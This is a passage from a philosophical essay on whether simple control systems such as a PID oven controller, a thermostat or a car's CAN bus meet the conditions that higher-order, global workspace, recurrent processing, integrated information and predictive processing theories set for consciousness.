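The usual reply is that a rock isn't a mental state. Lycan regards this as partly a point about words, because we call a mental state conscious when its owner is aware of being in it, and we don't use the word that way for rocks. Rosenthal adds that the higher-order thought doesn't have to change the state it is about. There is something it is like for the person, not for the state, and the thought determines how the person's mind appears to them.

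This reply also gives higher-order theorists a reason to exclude the oven. The flag seems to be about a sensor, which is a piece of metal. Representing the sensor as faulty should not produce an experience, just as representing a rock as heavy should not.

One could answer that the flag represents the reading, not the metal, and since the reading is itself a representation, the flag would be a representation of a representation. Whether that is enough depends on what makes a state mental. If any representation with a function counts, the reading qualifies and the exclusion fails. If a mental state requires more than that, the theory must say what more without mentioning consciousness, because it uses mental states to explain consciousness.

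### McDermott's robots

Some theorists of self-representation accept that machines could be conscious. McDermott's theory in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness* is about how a system has to model itself. He argues that any intelligent robot would have something very like consciousness, and that this is what human consciousness is.

In one of McDermott's examples, a robot stands next to a bomb with a lit fuse. The robot has a model of its surroundings in which the symbol R stands for the robot. The model predicts that R will be destroyed unless R moves, and this prediction makes the robot roll away. But the model can't include the whole chain of causes, because one of those causes is the model's own prediction. The robot therefore has to treat R's next action as open, although it treats the bomb's behaviour as caused. He thinks free will is just this need to treat one's own next action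 as open.

McDermott gives a similar account of unpleasantness. In his example, a robot is searching a burning building for a baby when its sensors report extreme heat. Escaping would take a plan, not just a reflex, and the robot has to weigh escape against the search. The heat report keeps taking up computing time even if the robot decides to stay. The robot may avoid burning buildings because they are hot, but it has no further reason for avoiding heat, since its reasons have to stop somewhere. McDermott says that the robot's perception of the fire then has "something like a quale of unpleasantness". He adds that this would be only one aspect of an experience, because a burn and a bad smell can be equally unpleasant and still feel different.

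The PID controller has nothing comparable. It can't choose between a comfortable room and some other goal, so a preference would have no function in it. McDermott compares a system without preferences to a pool pump that keeps the water moving, and the oven is much like that.

The sensor flag comes closer to another part of McDermott's theory. Suppose a robot puts a straight stick into water. The output of its vision system indicates that the stick has bent, but the robot feels the stick and finds it still straight. To understand that the stick only looked bent, the robot has to use that output in two ways, as information about the stick and as information about the vision system. He calls the second use introspective access. The oven also uses its readings in both ways, first to set the heat and then to check the sensor.

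The oven still can't represent the difference between how warm it seems and how warm it is, whereas McDermott's robot remembers the mistaken report and can think about it as an appearance. McDermott contrasts people with archer fish, which shoot droplets at insects above the water. Their visual systems presumably correct for the bending of light automatically, so the fish never encounter a misleading appearance. He guesses that fish aren't conscious. So even a theory that allows for conscious robots can exclude very simple ones, and perhaps some animals.

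McDermott admits that his theory will sound like explaining consciousness away, and that he can't provide evidence that would outweigh our intuitions. His examples make it plausible that an intelligent robot would need to represent appearances, but they don't show that representing appearances is the same as having experiences, the claim most critics would reject.

### Learned and designed self-reference

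An engineer decided what the oven's flag means and when it comes on. Perhaps self-monitoring matters only if the system develops it itself. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) ran an experiment that separates learned self-reference from designed self-reference.

In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of small neural networks to cooperate. Each network had one of three private states, which it received as input only at the first of ten steps. At every step, both networks had to act correctly on both private states, so each had to communicate its own to the other. They could send one of six symbols or none. The researchers assigned no meanings to the symbols, and every pair developed its own code. Communication raised a network's accuracy about its partner's state from 33% (chance) to 91%.

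Each network also received an echo of its last message, and a quarter of the time the message was replaced with a random symbol. Sending a message carried a small penalty, so the networks usually stopped sending once they had communicated successfully. When the echo didn't match a network's original message, the network became more likely to send again.

Wu and Xiao anticipated the objection that the networks had merely learned to react to an extra input. They trained other pairs with different feedback and compared how much a forced mismatch in a network's own symbol raised its chance of speaking at the next step.

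| Feedback during training | Increase in chance of speaking |
|---|---|
| Echo of the network's own message | 23.1 percentage points |
| No echo | About 0 |
| The network's own symbol from a different round | About 0 |
| Both networks' symbols, in random order and without labels | 23.5 percentage points |

Feedback from a different round had the same statistics as a real echo, but the networks learned to ignore it. When the symbols were unlabelled, the networks had to identify their own, and they reacted much more strongly to a mismatch in their own symbol than in their partner's. The reaction also depended on the step, so it wasn't a fixed reflex. A mismatch at the first step raised the chance of speaking by 36 percentage points, but one at the third step raised it by less than 3, because by then the partner already had the answer.

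Wu and Xiao acknowledge that a thermostat also detects a mismatch and responds to it, but they think the important difference is where the standard of comparison comes from. A person chooses the thermostat's set-point or designs the rule for changing it, even when a higher-level controller applies that rule. In Wu and Xiao's experiment, the standard was the network's intended message, and the network had learned for itself which message to send in each state.

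This is a real difference between the networks and the oven, but it's unclear why it should matter for experience. An engineer could copy the trained network's numbers into a new machine, which would work in exactly the same way without having learned anything. If only the original could be conscious, experience would depend on a system's history, and the theory would face the same difficulty with Swampman as Dretske's does. If both could be conscious, then learning isn't what matters. The networks are also tiny, with a memory of 128 numbers each, and most people would be as reluctant to call them conscious as they would the oven. Wu and Xiao don't claim that the networks are conscious, and say that, as far as they know, their results don't meet the full requirements of any theory of consciousness.

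### Competition and broadcast

The psychologist Bernard Baars developed global workspace theory in the 1980s. He compared the mind to a theatre with a large audience of unconscious specialists, each doing its own job, such as recognising faces or controlling the hands. The specialists compete to put information on a small stage. Information that reaches the stage becomes available to the whole audience, and this is the information the person is conscious of. The theory doesn't require a system to represent its own states.

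The theory has three main parts: competition, limited capacity and global availability. Many processes compete to contribute, but only a few items can win at a time. Many processes can then use the winners. For example, someone who remembers a name can say it, write it down, picture the person or use the name to work out who else was at the party.

Baars's idea came partly from computing. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) traces it to earlier designs for artificial intelligence by Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and others. It would therefore be odd for a workspace theorist to rule out consciousness in a machine just because it is a machine.

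### A car's message network

Many cars contain a simple system with all three features. The small computers that control parts such as the brakes, engine and windows share a pair of wires called a CAN (Controller Area Network) bus. The wires can carry only one message at a time, and in the original version each message holds at most eight bytes of data.

Each message starts with an identifier, which also sets its priority. If several computers start sending at the same moment, they send their identifiers one bit at a time while checking what is on the wires. A 0 overrides a 1. A computer that sends a 1 but detects a 0 knows that a more important message is competing with its own, so it stops and tries again later. Suppose three computers start together:

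| Sender | Identifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 00010000000 | Wins |
| Engine | 00011000000 | Stops at the fifth bit |
| Window | 01100000000 | Stops at the second bit |

Messages compete for the bus, which has limited capacity. The brake message wins, continues without delay, and reaches every computer on the bus. If consciousness requires only this kind of competition and broadcast, then the car is conscious of its brakes.

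The most obvious reply is that a computer can receive a message without being able to use it. Each computer checks each message's identifier and discards those its designers didn't program it to use, as the window controller does with the brake message. In a person, by contrast, a conscious thought can affect speech, memory, planning and movement, often in combinations that nobody arranged in advance. This reply seems right, but it makes global availability a matter of degree. Engineers could program more of the computers to use more of the messages, and the theory's defenders would have to say how much use is enough for consciousness.

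Baars could add that conscious content must be informative, meaning that the processes receiving it have to adapt to it. Much of the traffic on a CAN bus repeats the same values and would fail this test, though a message about sudden braking might pass.

Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist who developed a brain-based version of the theory, could exclude the bus because it lacks what he calls ignition. Ignition occurs when a signal becomes strong enough to set off self-sustaining activity across much of the brain. A CAN message is usually over in less than a millisecond, and nothing sustains it. But engineers could make the winning message repeat for a third of a second, and it's hard to believe that this would make the car conscious.

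In 2017, Dehaene, Lau and Sid Kouider argued that machines could be conscious if they had the right architecture. Schwitzgebel describes a self-driving car of the kind they had in mind, with several input and output modules, a memory store and a central hub that brings information together. The CAN bus doesn't meet this description because it has no memory store and doesn't combine messages. An engineer could supply both by connecting a computer that stores the latest message of each kind and uses them together to plan a route. Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who doubts that such a car would be conscious can't accept the simplest version of the theory.

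### How much broadcast is enough?

Dehaene and Daniel Dennett give different answers. Dehaene holds that a content either enters the workspace, and so becomes available throughout the system, or doesn't. Dennett compared consciousness to fame, which comes in degrees. On his view there is no single workspace, and a content can influence many processes, several, or hardly any. A brake message that four of the car's computers use would have a very small degree of this influence.

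Schwitzgebel describes some evidence that partial fame happens in people. Certain illusions make one object look smaller than another of the same size, but when people reach for the objects, they open their fingers equally wide for both. The correct size guides their grip but not what they report. People also keep their balance by combining many sources of information that they can't fully report. Defenders of Dehaene's view can treat these cases as exceptions, or say that unconscious processes sometimes communicate without using the workspace.

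It is also uncertain whether broadcast and experience always occur together in people. Someone reading a book may or may not constantly feel their feet in their shoes. If they do, much of their experience lies outside the workspace, because unattended sensations have little effect on anything else. This is hard to settle by introspection because checking for the feeling might produce it, just as opening a refrigerator turns on its light.

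Widespread influence without consciousness is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks that broadcast is sufficient for consciousness. A speaker's wish to impress colleagues can affect their words, posture and choice of examples throughout a talk without being constantly on their mind. Lau similarly argues that stimuli people don't consciously see can sometimes influence a wide range of mental processes. A workspace theorist can reply that these influences are widespread but not in the workspace, and then has to explain the difference. The difference might be that people can introspect on whatever is in the workspace. As Schwitzgebel notes, defining the workspace that way would turn the theory into a higher-order theory.

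Cars can already meet the simplest form of a requirement for both self-monitoring and broadcast. A computer that detects a fault in its own wheel sensor can report the fault on the CAN bus, where the report competes with other messages and reaches every other computer. A theory that requires both would exclude the car only if it made at least one of the conditions stricter.

### The Conscious Turing Machine

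Lenore and Manuel Blum have tried to state precisely what a conscious machine would need. Their Conscious Turing Machine has about 17 million processors, roughly the number of cell columns in the human cortex, though they treat the number as adjustable. Its stage holds one chunk of information at a time, which contains a short message and a positive or negative value. The size of the value shows how important the message is, and the sign shows whether it is good or bad.

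The chunks compete in a knockout tournament with 24 rounds. Unlike on the CAN bus, the most important chunk doesn't always win, because then a slightly less important one would never have a chance. Suppose four chunks have weights of 1, 3, 4 and 2. In each match, a chunk's chance of winning is its share of the two chunks' total weight, and the winner carries that total into the next round. The second chunk beats the first three times in four and goes forward with a weight of 4. The winner of the other match goes forward with 6. The second chunk therefore wins the final four times in ten if it gets there, and its overall chance is 3/4 × 4/10 = 3/10. This equals its share of the original total weight of 10, so its position in the draw makes no difference.

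All the processors receive the winning chunk at the same moment. Blum and Blum call this conscious attention, but they say feelings require more. Each processor stores every broadcast, and later messages can refer back to earlier ones. The machine becomes consciously aware of a chunk when all the processors look up the earlier broadcasts it refers to. Over time, these references build up into an internal language and a model of the world that includes the machine itself.

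They illustrate this with a newborn machine that lacks oxygen. The processor that monitors oxygen submits chunks with larger and larger negative values until one wins and is broadcast. Every processor then has to spend time trying to make the value less negative, but none of them has a method for doing this. They take random actions until the machine cries, which opens its lungs. The broadcast about oxygen becomes the machine's first word for pain, and the machine learns to cry when other things go wrong.

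The CAN bus has almost none of this. Its computers don't build a shared language, learn from one another's messages or develop a model of the car. The Blums' further conditions therefore exclude the bus, although a bus on which every computer recorded and looked up old messages would meet their basic definition of awareness.

The Blums can't use the model to prove that such a machine would feel anything, because they assume as an axiom that a subjective experience arises whenever all the processors look up what a chunk refers to. Their theorem that the machine has subjective experiences depends on this axiom, so someone who doubts that looking up stored messages produces feelings has no reason to accept the theorem. They are open about starting from assumptions, and the model does show that a simple machine could have many of the features that theorists associate with consciousness.

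Some of the design's processors are gauges that monitor quantities such as fuel and temperature and signal that action is needed when something is wrong. A thermostat could be one of these gauges, and its signal that the room is too cold could win the competition and become part of the machine's experience. On the Blums' theory, the machine would then feel cold but the thermostat wouldn't, because they describe all the individual processors as unconscious.

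## Theories that require internal feedback or integration

The PID controller contains a feedback loop, because each new value of its running sum depends on the old one, though it has no workspace and no thoughts about its own states. Such loops are central to two scientific theories of consciousness. According to recurrent processing theory, perception becomes conscious when later stages of processing feed back to earlier ones. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, which requires loops.

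### Feedback in the visual system

When someone looks at a picture, signals first sweep forward from the eye through one visual area of the brain after another. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that this first sweep is unconscious, and that the person consciously sees the picture only when later areas send signals back that interact with activity in earlier areas. He considers this interaction, called recurrent processing, both necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

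Some of his evidence comes from experiments with pictures of a figure on a background. About 100 milliseconds after such a picture appears, activity in the first visual area rises where the figure is. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) explains that signals returning from later areas produce this rise. The rise disappears when anaesthesia or a second image keeps the viewer from seeing the figure.

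*A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* describes three more findings. If a second image follows the first after about 40 milliseconds, the first still sets off a forward sweep, but the second suppresses the feedback and the viewer doesn't see the first. If one eye receives a red face against green and the other receives the same picture with the colours swapped, both images set off a forward sweep, but the viewer sees only the one that is getting feedback at that moment. A magnetic pulse applied to the brain after the forward sweep has passed can also interfere with seeing.

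An image can affect people's behaviour even when they don't see it. In an experiment that Doerig and colleagues describe, one arrow followed another so quickly that people couldn't see the first, but they still responded faster to the second when both pointed the same way. This suggests that seeing takes more than detecting something and responding to it, which is all the simplest thermostat does.

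These experiments show that people don't see an image when the feedback is missing, but they can't establish that feedback is enough by itself, because every participant had a whole brain around their visual areas.

The brain also contains loops that don't seem to produce experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, point to circuits that run from the cortex through deeper structures and back, which are critical for many cognitive functions but apparently contribute nothing directly to experience.

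*Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* likewise finds strong evidence that feedback may be necessary, but none that settles whether it is sufficient. It also identifies a problem with testing Lamme's model. The model allows people to have experiences they can't report, so someone's report of seeing nothing doesn't count against it. If researchers then treat the feedback itself as the sign of experience, no experiment could find feedback without experience.

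### The controller's two loops

In its general form, the theory implies that any system is conscious if it feeds information back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. The PID controller arguably meets this condition. Someone could object that the running sum feeds only into its own next value, so there is only one stage. The older automatic-reset design avoids this objection because it smooths the controller's output, which is the last stage, and feeds it back into the calculation of the next output. But the two designs follow the same control law, so it would be strange if only one of them were conscious.

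Two neurons connected to each other also satisfy the general wording of Lamme's theory, as Herzog and colleagues pointed out in their small network argument. A defender of Lamme could restrict the theory to the kind of feedback in his experiments, which helps the brain separate a figure from its background. This would exclude the controller, whose loop only adds one number to another. The restriction is reasonable, but the experiments don't establish it, because they compare feedback with no feedback, not one kind of feedback with another.

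The loop through the heater and the room differs from Lamme's feedback, which goes directly from one stage of processing to an earlier one. The heater warms the air, and the controller then takes a new reading, just as it would if the sun had warmed the room.

The eye has a similar feedback loop through the outside world. Bright light makes the pupil shrink, which reduces the light reaching the retina and so affects the pupil again. Doctors test this reflex in unconscious patients. If such a loop were enough for experience, these patients would have an experience whenever a doctor shone a torch in their eyes.

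### How IIT measures integration

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced IIT in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) with a thought experiment in which a person and a photodiode, a simple light sensor, face a screen that turns on and off. Both can distinguish light from dark, but presumably only the person sees anything. Tononi argued that this is because the photodiode distinguishes only two possibilities, or 1 bit of information, while the person's brain rules out a vast number of other experiences, including every frame of every possible film.

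According to integrated information theory, having a lot of information doesn't make a system conscious unless the information is integrated. In *Qualia*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) imagine a camera with a million photodiodes. It can distinguish an enormous number of images, but each photodiode works independently, so separating them all wouldn't change what any of them did.

IIT's proponents begin with features that they think every experience has, and then ask what a physical system would need in order to have them. One feature is unity. In *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, Tononi and Koch (2014) point out that seeing the word HONEYMOON is a single experience, not one experience of HONEY plus another of MOON. Another is that an experience has definite borders, so it includes some things and leaves out others.

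One of the simplest systems that IIT's papers describe as conscious is a photodiode with a memory. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, build it from a detector and a memory. The detector has two inputs from outside and one from the memory, and turns on when at least two of the three are on. The memory turns on if the detector was on a moment earlier.

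Steady bright light turns on both outside inputs, and then the detector and the memory. If the light dims so that only one outside input is on, the memory supplies the second input that the detector needs, and both elements stay on. If both had been off, the same dim light would have left them off. A thermostat with two switching temperatures behaves much the same way when the room's temperature is between the two.

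IIT's calculation for this photodiode goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose a set of elements and hold everything outside it fixed. Here the set is the detector and the memory, and the light stays dim. With one outside input on, the detector turns on only if the memory was on, so each element copies the other.
2. Find out what the set's present state implies about its own previous and next states. If both elements are on now, both were on a moment ago and both will be on next. By chance alone, both would be on only one time in four.
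3. Cut the set by replacing connections between its parts with random noise. Try every such cut, and keep the one that makes the least difference.
4. Measure what that cut destroys. The result is Φ.

The 2023 version of the theory has a simple formula for how much a cut reduces a system's power over its own next state:

loss = p × log₂(p/q)

where p is the probability of the next state with the system intact and q is its probability after the cut. In the intact photodiode, p is 1. If noise replaces the connection from the memory to the detector, the detector comes on only half the time, so q is 1/2 and the loss is 1 bit. Cuts also affect what the present state implies about the past, so a full calculation has to include both directions. Oizumi and colleagues used an earlier and more elaborate measure, and they give the photodiode's Φ as 1.

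Measuring Φ by the least damaging cut makes sense if a system is only as unified as its weakest connection. The camera can be cut without destroying anything, so its Φ is zero despite its million photodiodes.

The last step is to compare overlapping sets of units, because on IIT only the set with the highest value is conscious. In one network of three units, Albantakis and colleagues calculate 0.17 for two of the units together, 0.13 for all three and 0.04 for one of the pair alone. IIT therefore implies that the pair has an experience and that the three units together don't have a second, fainter one.

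Herzog and colleagues asked how many consciousnesses would result from connecting two tiny conscious networks. Under this rule, the answer depends on the strength of the connection. Tononi and Koch apply the rule to two people talking. Together they form a system with some integration, but far less than either brain has, so each person has an experience and the pair has none of its own.

The 2023 version uses two numbers. The small φ in these comparisons measures how irreducible a set is, and the theory uses it to identify which sets are conscious. The capital Φ measures how much experience a conscious set has by adding up what its parts specify about one another. Φ depends heavily on the wiring. Six units in a ring, each copying the one before it, have a Φ of 7.65, while six units in a more varied network with many overlapping connections have a Φ of 11,452.

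### Which thermostats have any Φ

Oizumi and colleagues also describe an unconscious photodiode, whose detector sends a signal to an output and receives none back. The detector has no cause inside the system and the output has no effect inside it, so Φ is zero. The photodiode has the same layout as the two-neuron thermostat in the small network argument, with light in place of temperature. Φ is zero for any purely feedforward system, however large.

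IIT therefore does not make every thermostat conscious, though people often say it does. Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* that on IIT even a thermostat could have an extremely rudimentary consciousness, because it integrates the temperature it senses and responds to it. Their own description of a thermostat shows why this is wrong.

| Present state | Reading | Next state |
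|---|---|---|
| Off | Cold | On |
| On | Cold | On |
| Off | Hot | Off |
| On | Hot | Off |

A thermostat's next state depends only on the temperature reading, not on its present state. Passing a signal from a sensor to a heater is not integration in the sense used by integrated information theory (IIT).

IIT allows any set of elements, so one could include the room. The thermostat, the heater and the air form a loop, and together they might have a Φ above zero. But any experience would then belong to the heated room as a whole, and only if no overlapping set, such as some part of the heater, had a higher Φ.

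A thermostat that turns the heater on below 18 °C and off above 22 °C is a better candidate, because its present state can affect its next one. The 2023 version of IIT allows a single unit to be conscious by itself if it has causes and effects within itself. However, this thermostat's present state matters only between the two temperatures. Below 18 °C, for example, the heater comes on whatever state the thermostat was in. Since IIT holds the surroundings fixed, the thermostat would seem to have an experience only when the room is between 18 and 22 °C. The same applies to the photodiode, whose loop makes no difference in bright light because both outside inputs are on and the detector stays on whatever the memory does.

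On integrated information theory (IIT), the quality of an experience depends only on how the elements inside a system affect one another, whereas Dretske's theory ties it to what the experience represents. Oizumi and colleagues point out that a temperature detector with the same two elements as the photodiode would have exactly the same experience, which they describe roughly as "it is like this rather than not like this". On IIT, nothing in the two elements makes this experience about temperature, so the detector wouldn't experience cold.

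The PID controller's running sum affects its own next value whatever the temperature is, so the controller has a stronger claim to consciousness than either thermostat. Oizumi and colleagues describe four elements, each copying another, that form a conscious system even while all four are off. Φ depends on how the elements would respond if something changed them, so a controller whose room has settled at the set-point could still have some Φ.

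How much integrated information a controller has depends on its circuit, not its control law. Albantakis and colleagues show this with three devices that count coins and open a gate after the eighth. Each stores its running total in three binary units, and all three devices respond identically to every sequence of coins.

| Coin counter | Conscious systems it contains | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| First | One, made of all three units | 21.01 |
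| Second | One, made of all three units | 3.64 |
| Third | Three small ones | Low for each |

IIT gives no single answer for PID controllers because the calculation has to cover a system's physical parts. An analogue circuit that stores the accumulated error as charge on a capacitor would need a different analysis from a program on a chip, and Tononi and Koch suspect that digital hardware breaks up into many tiny conscious systems. Nobody can do the calculation for anything much larger than small example systems.

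### Aaronson and the conscious grid

It is fairly easy to accept that a photodiode with a Φ of 1 is conscious, because its experience would be so slight. Tononi and Koch compare the photodiode to matter one degree above absolute zero, which contains some heat although nobody would call it warm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found a case that this comparison doesn't make easier to accept.

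Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) that some simple circuits would have a huge Φ if they were large enough. One of his examples was a circuit for decoding error-correcting codes, which does nothing anyone would call intelligent. According to IIT, a large enough version would be far more conscious than a person.

Tononi accepted the result in a 14-page reply. He added that the circuit didn't need to be as well connected as Aaronson's, and that a flat square grid of XOR gates would be enough. An XOR gate, one of the simplest parts of a computer circuit, turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

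Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, puts the Φ of a grid with n gates at about √n, because cutting the grid in half severs about that many connections. A grid of 10,000 gates is 100 gates wide, so the cut severs about 100 connections. In a grid of a million gates, it severs about 1,000. A grid's Φ therefore grows without limit as gates are added, whereas a single line of gates has a tiny Φ at any length because one cut between neighbours separates its halves.

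Tononi thought that common sense was a poor guide to which systems are conscious, since people once found it obvious that the sun goes round the earth. Aaronson answered that a definition has to get the clear cases right before anyone can trust it on the hard ones. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, people would conclude that it didn't measure temperature. Aaronson considers it at least as clear that a person is conscious and a toaster isn't.

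Tononi also gave a reason to think the grid could be conscious. Someone who stares at a blank wall is aware of many locations and how they are arranged, and Tononi thinks a grid of mechanisms in the brain produces this experience of space. Aaronson replied that he also experiences the points along a rope as ordered, yet IIT assigns almost no Φ to a line of gates. This is a good objection to treating the structure of the experience as evidence by itself, though Tononi could say that the brain uses a better-connected network to experience the rope.

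Tononi and Aaronson also disagreed about the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex. People who lose most of it become clumsy and slur their speech, but they don't report any loss of consciousness. Its modules work largely independently, so its Φ is low under IIT, which Tononi counts as a success for the theory. Aaronson asks how Tononi can know that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own. If Tononi can assume that without a theory, Aaronson should be able to assume the same about the grid.

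Aaronson is right that the patients' reports can't show that the cerebellum feels nothing. But they are good evidence that the cerebellum isn't part of the consciousness the patients report, which is all IIT needs them to show. The theory allows small parts of the brain outside the main conscious system to have faint experiences of their own. This defence doesn't help with the grid, because the grid makes no reports and isn't part of anyone who makes them.

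### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues object to both IIT and recurrent processing theory, arguing from four premises that experiments can't test whether loops matter for consciousness.

1. Research on consciousness relies on physical measurements that ultimately depend on people's reports.
2. For any system with loops, there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse is also true.
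3. No experiment that measures only inputs and outputs can tell the two systems apart.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

Under these theories, loops are necessary for consciousness, so the theories are false if the feedforward system is conscious. No experiment could support the claim that it isn't.

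The PID controller is simple enough to unfold by hand. Its usual program keeps one running sum and updates it at every reading. An engineer could instead keep a list of the errors and add them up from the beginning each time. At the nth reading, the output is

uₙ = Kp·eₙ + Ki·(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)·Δt + Kd·(eₙ − eₙ₋₁)/Δt

With the gains from the earlier example and errors of 3, 2 and 1, this gives 10 + 6 − 5 = 11%, as before. The engineer could build it without loops by using a chain of storage cells. At each reading, every cell passes its error to the next cell, the newest error enters the first, and an adder combines all the stored errors. No signal travels back up the chain, and no total affects the next one.

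The chain can only have a finite number of cells. With 60 cells and a reading every minute, the new controller would match the old one for an hour and then start to lose the oldest errors. Storing ten years of readings would take about 5.3 million cells. That is wasteful when a single number would do, but it is not much for modern electronics. Someone could build an unfolded oven, whereas an unfolded brain is hardly more than a mathematical possibility.

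The two ovens would heat identically, and the loop through the heater would be the same in both, since unfolding changes only the inside of the controller. But on IIT, the first controller might have some experience because its running sum affects itself, while the chain as a whole would have none. A real storage cell may contain a tiny loop that holds its value, so each cell might count as a separate conscious system.

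Oizumi and colleagues compared a small network with loops, which has a Φ of 0.76, to a larger feedforward network that behaves the same way for at least four time steps but has a Φ of zero. They call the feedforward network a "zombie" because it behaves like the first without having any experience.

Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing a person's system for processing sound with a feedforward implant that sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person would still say that they enjoyed the sound of the rain, and would perform just as well in every hearing test. A theory that requires loops for consciousness would imply that the implant had removed or at least changed the experience.

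An engineer can also raise a system's Φ without changing its behaviour by inserting a network with a very high Φ, followed by a feedforward circuit that reverses the network's effect. These could in principle go between an oven's sensor and its controller. The oven would bake as before, but IIT would imply that it was more conscious than a person.

### IIT's reply

IIT's proponents accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. They have always held that determining whether a system is conscious requires looking at how it works, not just at what it does. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers are wrong to assume that only objective properties need a scientific explanation. They consider reports and brain activity essential tools, but hold that the thing to explain is experience itself.

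Tononi and Koch respond to the charge that their theory is untestable by proposing to test it first in people. Researchers can check whether integration falls when someone loses consciousness and rises when it returns. If the theory passes many such tests, they can cautiously extend it to newborns, animals and eventually photodiodes, just as scientists often apply well-tested theories to cases they can't observe.

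This is a fair account of how science works, but the human evidence has another possible explanation. Doerig and colleagues point out that loops let a brain do a great deal with few neurons. An awake brain may therefore have a high Φ because it processes information efficiently, in which case Φ would accompany consciousness in people without being identical to it. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart by studying human brains, and they lead to different conclusions about the unfolded oven.

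The unfolding argument may also apply more widely than intended. Doerig and colleagues exempt global workspace theory because a feedforward network can broadcast information too. But a giant table listing the right output for every possible history of inputs would match a person's behaviour for a limited time without broadcasting anything. If it is unscientific to require loops because a system without them can behave the same way, it should also be unscientific to require broadcasting. The same would be true of any theory on which consciousness depends on a system's internal workings.

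### The evidence for IIT

The best-known evidence comes from a test that IIT inspired. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response across the scalp. When the person is awake, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local or becomes much the same everywhere. Researchers distinguish these responses with a score based on how far a computer can compress the recording. Tononi and Koch reported that the score had fallen with loss of consciousness in every individual tested by then. But the score is only a proxy for Φ, and Doerig and colleagues note that different practical measures of integration give very different results.

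An experiment published in 2025 tested IIT against global workspace theory, using predictions that supporters of both theories had agreed on in advance. The Cogitate Consortium, an international group of laboratories, recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as an image was visible, which fitted IIT, but they didn't stay synchronised with one another, contrary to IIT's prediction. Important predictions of global workspace theory also failed, including that there would be a burst of activity when the image disappeared.

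Researchers remain unusually divided over IIT. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* (2024) reports that a prominent group of researchers had called it pseudoscience, partly because it implies that a grid of logic gates could be conscious while doing nothing. The paper adds that no prediction specific to IIT had quickly proved true. *Illuminating consciousness*, a 2026 review, classes IIT as empirically grounded but notes that critics consider some of its claims unfalsifiable. The review cites evidence that measures of integration rise from coma to waking, and from resting with closed eyes to watching a film.

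Both judgements can be correct, because the evidence comes from human brains and the most disputed claims are about grids and photodiodes. Researchers can test the measures on people because they already know roughly when someone is conscious from what people tell them. They can switch a PID controller off and on, but they don't know of any state in which it is conscious, so they can't test the measures on it in the same way.

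## Theories that require prediction, self-maintenance or life

Predictive processing, an influential theory in neuroscience, holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals that will arrive from the senses and works to reduce the difference between its predictions and the signals. A PID controller also acts to reduce an error. If reducing error were enough for experience, an oven with such a controller would be a strong candidate for consciousness. Theorists who want a narrower condition have proposed that a conscious system must also plan ahead, balance competing needs, or be alive.

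### How brains reduce prediction error

Millidge and colleagues describe a brain made of layers, each predicting the activity of the layer below. The lower layer sends up the error in that prediction, which the higher layer uses to improve its next one.

A person can reduce a prediction error in several ways. Someone who expects a warm shower and finds the water cold can come to perceive it as cold. They can also learn that this shower takes a minute to warm up, which will improve tomorrow's prediction. Or they can turn the tap until the water is as warm as they expected. Active inference is the version of the theory that treats action as a way of making predictions come true.

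Predictions seem to affect what people experience. The world looks still when people move their eyes, but it seems to move when they press on the side of an eyeball. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the brain predicts the visual effects of its own eye movements and cancels them out, which it can't do for the push of a finger. Even if prediction shapes human experience, a system might make predictions without experiencing anything.

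The theory weights each error by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. A signal that varies widely around the true value has low precision and counts for little. Suppose a system predicts that a room is at 20 °C and its sensor reads 18 °C. In a simplified version of the mathematics, the system looks for the estimate that makes this quantity smallest:

½ × [sensor precision × (reading − estimate)² + prediction precision × (estimate − prediction)²]

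If the sensor's precision is 1 and the prediction's is 3, the best estimate is 19.5 °C and the quantity is 1.5. Finding that estimate corresponds to perception. The system could also turn on a heater, and the quantity falls to zero once the room and the reading reach 20 °C.

If the prediction's precision were 99, the best estimate would be 19.98 °C. The system would barely revise its estimate, so heating the room would be almost the only way to reduce the error.

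### PID control as active inference

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, derived the PID control law from this idea. They gave the controller a simple model in which the quantity it regulates, such as temperature, always returns quickly to the set-point. They made this prediction so strong that the controller's estimate stays at the set-point whatever the sensor reads, so the controller can reduce its errors only by acting.

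The controller makes three predictions: that the temperature is at the set-point, that it isn't changing, and that its rate of change isn't changing either. Each has its own error and its own precision, so the rule for action is

change in output = P₀ × (set-point − reading) − P₁ × (rate of change) − P₂ × (change in that rate)

where P₀, P₁ and P₂ are the three precisions. Engineers already use this form of PID control, in which the controller calculates how much to change its output at each step and adds the result to its last output.

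| In active inference | In the PID controller |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The set-point, with the temperature steady |
| Precision of the temperature reading | Integral gain |
| Precision of its rate of change | Proportional gain |
| Precision of the change in that rate | Derivative gain |
| Action | Change in the heater's output |

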